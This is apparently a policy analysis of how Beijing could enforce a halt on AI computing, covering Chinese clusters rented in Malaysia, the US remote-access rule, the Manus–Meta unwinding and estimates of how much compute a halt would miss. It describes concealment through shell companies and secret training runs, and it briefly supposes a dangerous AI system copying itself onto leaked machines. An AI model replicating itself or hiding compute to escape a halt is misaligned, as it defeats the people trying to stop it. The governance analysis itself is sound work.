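Washington can threaten a rented cluster's operator with the loss of its chip supply, the host government can send police or have the power cut, and the operator can shut the machines down within minutes. Beijing can't do any of these things itself, and whether any of the three would act for Beijing depends on the emergency.

If an AI system were visibly causing harm, the host government would have its own reasons to act. Malaysia, for example, would want to shut down a cluster that was attacking its banks. Its difficulty would be finding the right cluster among 117 data centres, and the Chinese developer could greatly speed up the search by identifying the building.

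A pause agreed between Beijing and Washington would in some respects be even easier to enforce offshore. American officials would want to check that Chinese developers were not continuing abroad the work they had promised to stop at home. The new rule should help them. Tang reports that data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users, and licence applications will add detail. By spring 2027 Washington may have a better list of large Chinese clusters in South-East Asia than Beijing does, unless Chinese developers report their rentals to Beijing. Beijing would then depend on a rival for part of its own enforcement, and each side might suspect the other of leaving useful machines running.

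A halt would be hardest to carry out if Beijing ordered it alone and wouldn't share its evidence. An operator in Johor would receive an unexplained demand from a foreign state to give up revenue. Malaysian officials would ask for a legal basis. Washington might welcome the loss of Chinese computing, or it might suspect a trick and tell the operator to preserve the machines for examination. The Chinese tenant could still end its own computing jobs, so the halt would depend almost entirely on Beijing's power over the tenant.

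The US, Malaysia and the data centre's operator would also act at very different speeds. The US rule gives existing data centres 90 days, and blacklisting a company involves several agencies. Malaysia issued its notice about Megaspeed in about a day, but the notice only asked operators to act. The operator is the fastest of the three and has the most to lose from a shutdown. Before an emergency, Beijing could have Chinese developers add a clause to their leases requiring the owner to shut down the cluster at the tenant's request and keep it off while the tenant continues to pay rent. The clause would need no treaty, and the owner, still receiving rent, would not be tempted to find another customer.

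### Fewer rentals or better-hidden ones?

The resale of unused servers and Chinese companies' shift towards domestic chips both suggest that the US rule will reduce the largest offshore clusters. Investors in Johor have also become more selective, according to a property consultant quoted by Mustaffa, and projects that depend on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. But all of this happened within about two weeks of the rule, when existing clusters still had until February to get a licence, so it mostly reflects decisions about future capacity.

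It is difficult to hide a large cluster by splitting it up. To keep each site below the threshold, the owner of the 90,000 H100e in ByteDance's reported arrangement would have to divide them among about 120 unconnected sites, slightly more than the number of data centres in Malaysia. ByteDance couldn't then use them together for one large training run, since connecting the sites would make them "linked". It could still use them to serve finished models to customers.

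Concealing the customer looks more promising than concealing the chips. A developer could rent through a company whose Chinese owner does not appear in any register, or buy time from a reseller that does little to check its customers. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and foundries to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but an operator with unused capacity has little incentive to do so thoroughly.

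The rule's future is uncertain too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi during a fragile trade truce. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's current term for AI in general, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text and directed its release. The White House could therefore soften the rule as part of a wider bargain, or approve enough licences to leave much of the trade intact.

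On the present evidence, Chinese developers' total offshore compute will probably grow more slowly or shrink, and a larger share of it will run through intermediaries. The effect on Beijing's practical control would be mixed. If ByteDance replaces a cluster in Johor with Chinese chips in its data centre in China, Chinese inspectors could examine those chips and power companies could cut their electricity. But even a cooperative government in Kuala Lumpur might not know which machines to switch off if a smaller developer moves its work to a reseller that conceals its customers.

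## Beijing's hold over Chinese companies and staff operating abroad

The people who decide what a cluster in Johor computes often work in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shenzhen. As tenants, they can end a training run remotely, without help from the landlord or the owner of the chips. If Beijing controls the tenant, it can therefore stop the run even though Chinese inspectors may have no access to the cluster. This is the strongest argument against the claim that offshore compute would escape a halt order, and it is probably correct for the largest Chinese developers.

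Beijing can use pressure to control a company's computing abroad only if it knows about the computing, the company has something in China that it fears losing, and the person Beijing pressures can stop the machines. A chief executive in Beijing may not have the passwords to a cluster that a team in Singapore runs, in which case pressuring the executive would work only if the team followed instructions.

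### What Beijing can use

Personal pressure is Beijing's fastest means of control, because officials can summon an executive who lives in China on the same day. Beijing also has some hold over a founder who has moved abroad but has relatives in China, although pressure through family takes longer than an order given in person.

Beijing can also threaten a company's business. MIIT can suspend its telecoms licences, and the CAC can have its apps removed from Chinese app stores. A developer that sells mainly to Chinese customers could lose most of its income within days, but the threat means little to a company that has left the Chinese market.

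An exit ban keeps people in China, where officials can question or detain them. It can stop an engineer who lives in Singapore from leaving after a visit home, but it can't bring back one who stays abroad.

Investment review lets the NDRC block or reverse deals, but it is far too slow for an emergency. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, puts the longest possible review at about 150 working days, or seven months. The power would be more useful in advance. For example, the NDRC could approve a Chinese company's data centre abroad only if staff in China can shut it down remotely.

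China's rules on exporting data apply when a developer sends training data out of the country. By the time a training run starts, the data is usually already on disks in Malaysia. The rules would still give officials an easy way to charge a company that refused to stop the run.

Finally, the state telecoms carriers could block traffic to a data centre abroad, though this might not stop the work inside it.

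### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

The best evidence of Beijing's reach over a company that has moved abroad is Manus, which makes an AI agent of the same name that plans and carries out long tasks on its own. An analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, published by the legal directory Chambers, traces the product to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company set up in April 2022. A related company in Singapore followed around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a US venture capital firm. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

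On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining the US company Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
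| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces the sale to Meta | 0 |
| 8 January 2026 | China's Commerce Ministry says it will assess the deal | 10 |
| 25 March | The press reports that the founders can't leave China | 86 |
| 27 April | The NDRC's review office prohibits the acquisition | 119 |
| 11 August | Manus tells users that it will become independent again | 225 |
| 24 August | Deadline for users to save data before Manus deletes it | 238 |
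| 3 September | The press reports that Manus is operating independently | 248 |

Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, were living in Singapore when the NDRC summoned them to Beijing in March. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance, not a formal exit ban, though the distinction probably made little practical difference to the two men. The Commerce Ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

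The order of 27 April required the parties to withdraw from the deal and restore the situation before it. Meta did not contest the order, according to The Next Web's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (2026). In August Manus told customers that it would delete some of the data they had created since the day of the sale. AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) quotes the company as giving "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" as part of the reason. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the original founding team is running the company again. It is unclear whether the founders are allowed to travel.

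Beijing took almost four months to prohibit the deal, and the parties took about four more to separate. An emergency might allow only hours to stop a training run. But much of the delay came from legal review and from separating the companies' data and staff, which a halt wouldn't require. The summons to Beijing is the closest parallel to a halt order, and the founders obeyed it. They may have gone because they expected to negotiate, since Chinese investment reviews normally allow talks before a decision. Another founder, knowing what happened to them, might stay in Singapore and offer to talk by video instead.

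It is also unclear whose fear of Beijing decided the outcome. Meta's consumer apps are blocked in China, but Morgan Lewis points out that Beijing can also gain leverage from an acquirer's suppliers and revenue there. Meta may have given in to protect its suppliers and revenue in China, to protect the founders, or because the product was worth much less with its creators stuck in China.

Beijing's order on Manus concerned ownership and did not stop computing abroad. Customers continued to use the service while the order was in force. Any private instruction from Beijing to a company to end a job on foreign machines may have left no public trace.

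### Where the technology came from

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but Chambers reconstructs how Chinese law could still apply. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and the security review rules extend to deals that give a foreigner actual control over important information technology. The NDRC can order the parties to reverse a completed deal, and the law allows no appeal.

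The NDRC's order refers to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a Singapore company. Chambers infers that officials saw the product, its technology and its team as one continuous thing that began in China, whichever company now owned it. Morgan Lewis says more definitely that the NDRC looked at where the company developed the technology, where the engineers gained their expertise and how the intellectual property left the original Chinese company. Both accounts are lawyers' inferences, because the published order gives no reasons, but the word "project" fits them well.

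The NDRC also had practical reasons to use investment law instead of export controls. China's list of controlled technologies did not specifically cover large language models or AI agents at the time, and export controls would not have let officials reverse a completed sale.

Beijing could use the same reasoning to claim authority over a Chinese-made model wherever it runs. A Chinese court might accept that claim, but that wouldn't make a technician in Johor unplug a server. Morgan Lewis argues that Beijing's power to enforce such decisions depends on how many ties the parties still have to China, such as relatives, revenue, customers and employees. Its power to enforce a halt order probably depends on the same ties.

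### The rules of 2026

Beijing has since strengthened its hold over technology and people leaving China, although some of the new measures are only drafts or press reports.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Possible use in a halt |
|---|---|---|
| State Council regulation on outbound investment | In force since 1 July | General authority over Chinese investors abroad |
| NDRC measures on outbound investment | In force since 1 December | Records of overseas projects and their owners |
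| Exit and entry regulation | In force since 15 September | Legal basis for keeping key staff in China |
| Travel approvals for AI staff and some relatives | Reported by Bloomberg; no published rule | Keeps people who can stop a job within reach |
| Registration before exporting listed technologies | In force since 16 October | Names of exporters, recipients and countries |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft; comments closed on 15 November | Power to refuse the transfer of advanced models |

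The State Council regulation has 34 articles and lets officials investigate when Chinese investors face barriers abroad, according to Ma (2026), in *China's new regulation on outbound investment takes effect*. The NDRC's detailed measures followed in October. Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026) says they replace rules from 2017.

Accounts of the purpose of China's new outbound-investment rules differ. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* (2026) argues that they make the Manus approach standard, allowing Beijing to review a deal because the technology originated in China. Jennings's *Beijing asserts control over China’s offshore tech transfers with landmark law* (2026) also interprets the regulation as a claim over technology transfers abroad. State media present the rules mainly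 as protection for Chinese companies against hostile foreign governments. The rules can serve both purposes, since protecting an overseas data centre and shutting it down require much of the same information.

Beijing's information about Chinese companies' investments abroad will be patchy. Global Times' *China’s revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026) explains that the NDRC must approve projects in sensitive countries and sectors. Its examples of sensitive sectors, weapons and cross-border water resources, do not include computing. For other direct investments, companies only have to file a record. The NDRC handles filings for projects of $300 million or more and for all projects by centrally owned state companies, while provinces handle the rest.

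The servers in the alleged Supermicro smuggling scheme cost about $31,000 per chip ($2.5 billion ÷ 80,000). At that price, $300 million would buy about 9,600 chips, so a private company could build quite a large cluster abroad and file only with its province. A company that rents chips from a foreign owner may have no investment to report except the subsidiary that signs the lease.

The travel approvals are harder to confirm because the reports rely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to go abroad. On 28 September it reported that officials had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which relays that report, cites two sources who knew of several specialists informed of the family rule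 by officials. Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026) adds that the list will probably grow, and that the exit and entry regulation lets authorities stop people from leaving if they might endanger China's industrial or technological security. The South Korean outlet iNews24 also dates the regulation to mid-September.

These approvals would make a halt easier to carry out because the engineers who control offshore computing jobs would be more likely to be in China when it began. The approvals may also drive some talented people to leave for good. Bloomberg's report suggests that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving.

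### Controls on exporting models

In July the Commerce Ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies about tighter export controls, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Officials were considering limits on exports of training data and foreign downloads of the most advanced models. They also asked whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. Companies warned that tighter controls could slow innovation.

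The draft of 16 October was milder on several of these points. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that near-automatic licences would cover open-source releases, chip designs sent abroad for manufacture, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas. Lobbying may explain the change, although officials could have had their own doubts. Companies had about three months to make their case, time they wouldn't have under an emergency order.

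*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft's tests for a large model include using more than 10²⁶ operations in training, having more than two trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten for capability. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed.

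The controls may not cover a model that a company trains abroad, however. The ministry's spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology moves out of China. A model that a developer trains from scratch in Johor is created outside China, so only the software and know-how the developer sent there would clearly have crossed the border. Putting a finished, restricted model on foreign servers would count as an export, though offering it to foreigners through an app or website would not, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also explains.

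The registration requirement already applies. Under the Commerce Ministry's announcement of the draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreigner take control of it. They must give the recipient's identity, the country and the intended use. In a longer statement carried by Ifeng, the ministry says registration will help it understand demand for such exports and prevent risks. A developer that only runs its own code on rented chips might not have to register, though the ministry can extend the requirement to other cases by notice.

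Leading developers seem to have cooperated quickly. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration, six days after it began. They had a strong incentive to register because it gave them permission to release and license models abroad. Their speed is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to an order that only cost them money.

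### Cutting the link to a running job

Blocking the connection from China would probably not stop a training run already under way abroad, at least not immediately. The run continues after an engineer in China logs off, because the chips exchange data with each other and save copies of the model on nearby disks.

Some jobs that depend on servers in China would fail sooner. A training run that reads its data from storage there would soon have none left, and one that checks passwords with a server there might be unable to restart after a fault. Faults are common in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips. Good software can restart a run on spare machines, but eventually an engineer has to step in. A large run might last for hours or days without one, though a capable team in Singapore could keep it going until it finished. Engineers in China could also reconnect through a third country that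 the carriers had not blocked.

Officials would do better to have the developer's engineers end the jobs and close the accounts, check the result, and then block the connection. Blocking it too early would lock out the engineers, who are best placed to stop the work.

Beijing could prepare to use the link as an off switch by requiring developers to run offshore jobs with a small program that ends them unless a signal arrives from China every hour. It could then stop the computing by blocking the connection, without help from Malaysia or the chips' owner. An accidental network failure would also stop the job, but the developer would lose only the work since the last saved copy. A company determined to cheat could remove the program, so this would work best with tenants that already expected to obey.

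### A large company with its business in China

A company might earn most of its revenue in China, employ most of its engineers there and rent a large cluster in Johor. To stop the company's work on that cluster, Chinese officials could call the chief executive, who would call the head of infrastructure, whose staff would cancel the jobs. Cancelling them takes minutes, and the whole process could plausibly take a few hours if officials already knew whom to call and the order was clear.

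The company would risk far more by refusing than it would lose by complying. At the Supermicro price, the 36,000 chips in ByteDance's reported Malaysian cluster would cost about $1.1 billion. If they last four years, two weeks of use is worth about $11 million. Beijing fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021, roughly 250 times as much. This comparison omits the value of a lead over competitors, which could be much larger than the cost of the idle chips, but competitors under the same order would also have stopped.

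Secret cheating is a greater danger than open refusal. The company might stop its best-known training run but keep a smaller one going under another name. Beijing could check by demanding the cluster's scheduling records from the company's offices in China. Many engineers would also have to keep the secret, and the travel approvals make it harder for a worried engineer to leave the country.

### A start-up whose people have left

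By late 2025, Manus closely resembled a company with founders and staff in Singapore, American and European customers, and a parent company in the Cayman Islands, but its founders could still be persuaded to come to Beijing. If they had stayed away, the NDRC could have frozen any assets they had in China and put pressure on relatives. These steps might have worked in time, but they would have been unlikely to stop a training run the same night.

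Washington might not have much control over such a company either. The US rule of 19 November would not cover it, because neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent is in China, so it could rent a large cluster without appearing on either government's list. However, Morgan Lewis expects US regulators to treat such companies as still subject to Beijing, which could lead to closer US scrutiny.

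Beijing would have the best chance of compliance if the founders agreed with the order. If an AI system were visibly causing damage, many of them would probably comply without being threatened. They would have little reason to comply if Beijing gave no evidence, or if they suspected it of trying to recover a business it had lost. Beijing would then need the Singapore government's help.

Such start-ups are likely to be small, since the companies with the most money for chips still have large businesses in China. The Next Web reports that Moonshot and StepFun have instead considered moving their legal home to the mainland, partly because registration abroad no longer protects them and partly because it may be easier to list their shares in China.

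### A shell company with a hidden customer

A shell company registered in Singapore could rent 2,000 chips, name itself as the only user and give the passwords to a developer in China. Beijing could not use any of its leverage over the developer until officials learned who the developer was.

Beijing might easily find out about a developer's offshore computing if the developer is hiding it only from Washington. It could order every major AI company to declare its offshore computing in confidence, including what it rents through others. A company with a large business in China would risk a great deal by lying. But it would also fear that its declaration might leak to Washington, as owners of smuggled chips would, and the November rule has strengthened that fear.

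A small developer that hides from both governments is much harder to find. Payments are one lead, because money leaving China passes through banks that must follow the country's foreign-exchange rules. But the developer could pay from revenue earned abroad. The state carriers might notice a steady encrypted connection to a data centre in Johor, though thousands of ordinary businesses have similar ones. An investigator could follow these leads, but it would take weeks rather than hours.

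The landlord or cloud company hosting a suspicious cluster might know more about who is renting it, and Washington can ask them. AsiaOne reports that China and the United States set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September. In an emergency, Beijing could use that channel to ask Washington who the renter was. But if the developer rented through a shell company, it probably did so to hide its identity from Washington.

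## How much computing a halt order might miss

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese developers had access to about 2.8 million H100e in early 2026, more than a third of it in rented or company-built clusters abroad. How much computing a halt order would miss depends on the size of each part of this stock and the share of each that would stop. Researchers have estimated the sizes, but nobody has measured the shares.

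### Where the 2.8 million comes from

| Category | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales by Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | An earlier estimate for 2024 and a simulation for 2025 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and production estimates |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | A simulation based on known projects |
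| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue. H20s make up nearly half of that category. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed, but its large amount of fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running a finished model. China bought about 1.5 million H20s. If a halt missed many of them, the H100e figure would understate how much useful computing remained.

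Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. The main doubt about these chips is whether they reach their advertised speed.

The estimates for smuggled and rented chips are much weaker. They rely on simulations in which an analyst gives each unknown quantity a range, draws random values from those ranges many thousands of times and looks at the spread of the results. A single news event, the Supermicro indictment, raised ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. For computing abroad, the biggest unknown was a cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses with the US company Oracle. ChinaTalk also added a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters.

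The overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million runs from the sum of the four estimates' lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. If the errors are independent, all four estimates would rarely be that far off in the same direction, so the range is probably too wide. But it doesn't allow for mistakes in the methods.

### A second estimate that agreed

Another ChinaTalk analyst, who did not see the first result until both were finished, estimated China's total from the work its AI systems do. Running models for users would keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e. Training adds 128,000. The analyst then assumed that 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which put the total at 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e.

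The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the assumption that 20% of chips are working. The estimate would have been 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for work. Training keeps only about 34,000 H100e busy on average over a year. Dividing the roughly 271,000 working chips by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

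The analyst could also have erred in the opposite direction. The analyst assumed that one H100e handles about 800,000 tokens an hour for business customers. The Chinese government reported 140 trillion tokens a day for March 2026, which at that rate would require over seven million H100e, more than any central estimate of what China has. Either chips are much faster than the analyst assumed, or the government counts many tokens that take little computing, or demand is higher than the analyst thought.

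Later figures mostly fit the supply count. Epoch AI's higher central estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e, would bring the total to about three million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) puts rented computing between 670,000 and nine million H100e. The upper figure is roughly all the capacity that cloud companies worldwide could have rented out, and King thinks the true figure is near the lower one. The stock inside China has since grown, and the official total reached about 2.2 million H100e in June 2026. Meanwhile, the US rule of November has begun to limit renting.

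### Adding up what keeps running

For each category, the computing that a halt misses is its size multiplied by the share that does not stop:

missed computing = Σ size × (1 − share that stops)

Suppose a halt order stops 95% of legal chips in China, whether imported or Chinese-made, 70% of smuggled chips, and 60% of chips abroad. These rates are assumptions, though the one for smuggled chips has a rough basis. If about a quarter of smuggled chips are unregistered and keep running, and 95% of the rest stop, about 70% stop overall.

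- Legal chips in China: 1,364,000 × 0.05 ≈ 68,000
- Smuggled chips: 452,000 × 0.30 ≈ 136,000
- Chips abroad: 1,026,000 × 0.40 ≈ 410,000

About 614,000 H100e, or 22% of the total, would keep running, two-thirds of it abroad. That is close to all the computing that xAI, a leading US developer, had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The next table changes one rate at a time and then all three together.

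| Case | Legal chips that stop | Smuggled chips that stop | Chips abroad that stop | Still running (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 95% | 70% | 60% | 614,000 | 22% |
| Weak control of legal chips | 85% | 70% | 60% | 751,000 | 26% |
| Strong control of legal chips | 99% | 70% | 60% | 560,000 | 20% |
| Most smuggled chips stay hidden | 95% | 35% | 60% | 772,000 | 27% |
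| Police trace most smuggled chips | 95% | 90% | 60% | 524,000 | 18% |
| Most tenants abroad ignore the order | 95% | 70% | 20% | 1,025,000 | 36% |
| Nearly all tenants abroad obey | 95% | 70% | 95% | 255,000 | 9% |
| All three rates low | 85% | 35% | 20% | 1,319,000 | 46% |
| All three rates high | 99% | 90% | 95% | 110,000 | 4% |

Compliance abroad affects the result most, because the category is large and the plausible rates are far apart. Raising the rate from 20% to 95% changes the result by 770,000 H100e, about three times as much as the range for smuggled chips does. But each percentage point has the largest effect among legal chips in China, at nearly 14,000 H100e, so Beijing can't neglect ordinary data centres while it looks for smuggled servers.

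The 60% rate for stopping chips abroad is probably too low for the first days of a clear order, because Beijing has influence over the largest tenants. If those tenants rent most of the computing, the share missed would be closer to 9% than to 22%. These figures count a chip as stopped once its Chinese tenant leaves, even if the owner then rents it to someone else.

The US rule could also change the result. If half of the rented computing moved to legal chips in China, the leak in the starting case would fall to about 15%. If smuggled chips replaced that half instead, the leak would be 20%.

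A long halt would miss more. If about 30% of the stopped AI compute came back, as happened with cryptocurrency mining after the 2021 ban, the missed compute would grow from 614,000 H100e to about 1.3 million, or 45% of the original stock.

### What one training run needs

A widely used threshold for a very large training run is 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but in a large run the chips wait for data much of the time, so 40% of peak speed is a reasonable assumption.

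10²⁶ ÷ (0.40 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

The run needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 1% of the 2.8 million, so the 614,000 H100e still running could handle about 21 such runs at once. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations use 298 million H100e-hours a year for all their training, which would be enough for only about four such runs.

Even 10²⁶ operations may be more than a leading model requires. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without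 exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. An order that banned only runs above that size would therefore have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

The disclosure worried people who hope to enforce a pause by monitoring large clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for most proposed international agreements that depend on verifying computing, and added that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, a forum user, replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could match it with about 10²⁶.

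A Chinese developer working in secret might not do as well. Anthropic doesn't publish its methods, and a rival without them would need more operations to train an equally capable model. Developers also run many experiments before a final training run. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training all use it. A team that had finished its experiments before the halt would need much less computing than one starting from scratch.

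Older models needed far less computing. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, equivalent to running about 1,200 chips for 100 days. A cluster of that size would draw around 2.3 megawatts, only slightly above the threshold at which Shanghai checks a computing site's energy use.

### Why scattered chips are worth less

Chips with enough total capacity for 21 training runs can't carry out all 21 unless they are grouped in large enough clusters. A buyer of 300 smuggled H100s would need almost 27 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and about 13 months to repeat DeepSeek's V3 run. Slow data transfer would limit the benefit of connecting many such buyers' sites over the internet. During training, each group of chips works on different text, and the groups then combine their corrections to the model. For a model with a trillion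 parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is two terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. A large run might combine corrections 100,000 times, so the transfers alone would take about 50 years.

Developers can reduce the waiting by combining corrections less often. If they do so once every 500 steps, the delay in this example falls to about five weeks, though the model may learn less well. Each site must still hold the whole model, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter with common training methods. For this model that is 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s. Sites with one or two servers couldn't take part, but a group of medium-sized sites with good connections might.

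Even inside one building, links between chips slow the work. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries with two million H100e each. One has 300,000 of the newest chips, tightly connected in a few data centres. The other has 50,000 of them, spread over several clusters, and makes up the difference with about 6.5 million older or weaker chips. Only the first country can train the next generation of models. When links are too slow or unreliable, corrections arrive late and the training may fail.

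Chinese clusters have had this problem. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes "fake" and "pseudo" clusters of 10,000 chips and particular difficulties with Huawei clusters. A site's advertised chip total is therefore a poor guide to the largest run it can support.

The age of smuggled chips is a smaller handicap. Eighteen of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Smuggled Hopper chips would therefore still be useful for training if someone gathered enough of them. But 29,000 H100s need about 58 megawatts with cooling, which a power company would notice. They also need engineers who can manage a training run that size, and such engineers are scarce.

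The computing abroad is already in large blocks. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At 2.5 H100e each, those chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 11 weeks. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia is more than twice as large. The delay in communicating with China almost certainly does not make chips abroad unsuitable for large training runs, because a run needs little contact with China once it has started. ChinaTalk suggests the opposite in its supply count.

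How much frontier training continues abroad after a halt order depends on who ignores the order as well as how much computing they use. If 40% of the rented computing keeps running, frontier training could continue almost unhindered if two or three large developers are using it, but little will take place if the 40% is spread across hundreds of small customers.

Scattered chips are more useful for improving an existing model. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it based on its results. Separate servers can make the attempts, and only the adjustments need fast links. The gains can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models performed almost equally after their first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of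 capabilities. Someone with a few hundred chips and a good published model could make some progress this way, though probably much less than a leading laboratory would.

### Stopping one dangerous system

If a dangerous system runs only in one company's data centre, Beijing could stop it even if the order missed nearly all of the country's other chips. The 22% leak would matter only if it included that data centre.

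Once the system can copy itself, almost any leak is too large. Two eight-H100 servers have enough memory to run a trillion-parameter model. The 614,000 H100e in the starting case could hold about 38,000 copies, and a leak of 0.1% would still leave room for more than 170. Officials would do better to find out which machines the system could reach than to raise the national compliance rate from 95% to 99%.

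### Stopping frontier training

A halt on frontier training can work even if it misses many chips, as long as they are scattered, but not if it misses one large connected cluster. How large a cluster would have to be to defeat the halt depends on how long the halt lasts.

| Length of halt | H100s needed for 10²⁶ operations | H100s needed for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 209,000 | 21,000 |
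| 100 days | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| One year | 8,000 | 800 |

To reach 10²⁶ operations during a two-week halt, a developer starting a training run from scratch would need a cluster more than twice the size of ByteDance's reported one in Malaysia. A halt order that missed a few medium-sized clusters would therefore do little harm, unless they could be used to finish a run already under way. A run that was 90% complete would need only a tenth as many chips to finish in the same two weeks.

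Running for a year, 8,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁶ operations. If 10²⁵ operations were enough for a dangerous model, as few as 800 could train one in the same time, and a site that small could fall below Shanghai's threshold for energy checks. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold in US safety laws from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. Beijing would have a similar reason to set a low limit during a long halt, but it would then have to inspect many more sites.

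### Stopping all AI use

Leakage matters most for a halt on all AI use, because a small amount of computing can serve many people. Based on ChinaTalk's demand estimate, 431,000 H100e, or 15% of the stock, could handle all the work that Chinese AI systems do for users. If a halt order missed 22% of the stock, those chips would in principle be enough to serve everyone as before.

Use would fall much further than this suggests, because Beijing could close the best-known apps within hours and hidden services could not easily replace them. The remaining use would be private, by companies, laboratories and people who already had access.

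That remainder would be extremely hard to eliminate. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users, sending a few short questions a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. At the speed it assumes for business customers, they would need closer to 16,000, still less than 1% of the 2.8 million total. Beijing would also have to decide whether the order covered small models on phones and laptops, which that total does not include.

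### Copies outside Beijing's reach

Even full compliance with a halt order would not stop people abroad from running published Chinese models they had already downloaded. By Epoch AI's count, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, about seven times ChinaTalk's total for China, so most of the computing power that could run these models is outside China. Halting Chinese training would prevent a model's developer from making a stronger version, but shutting down existing copies would require other governments and cloud companies to find them.
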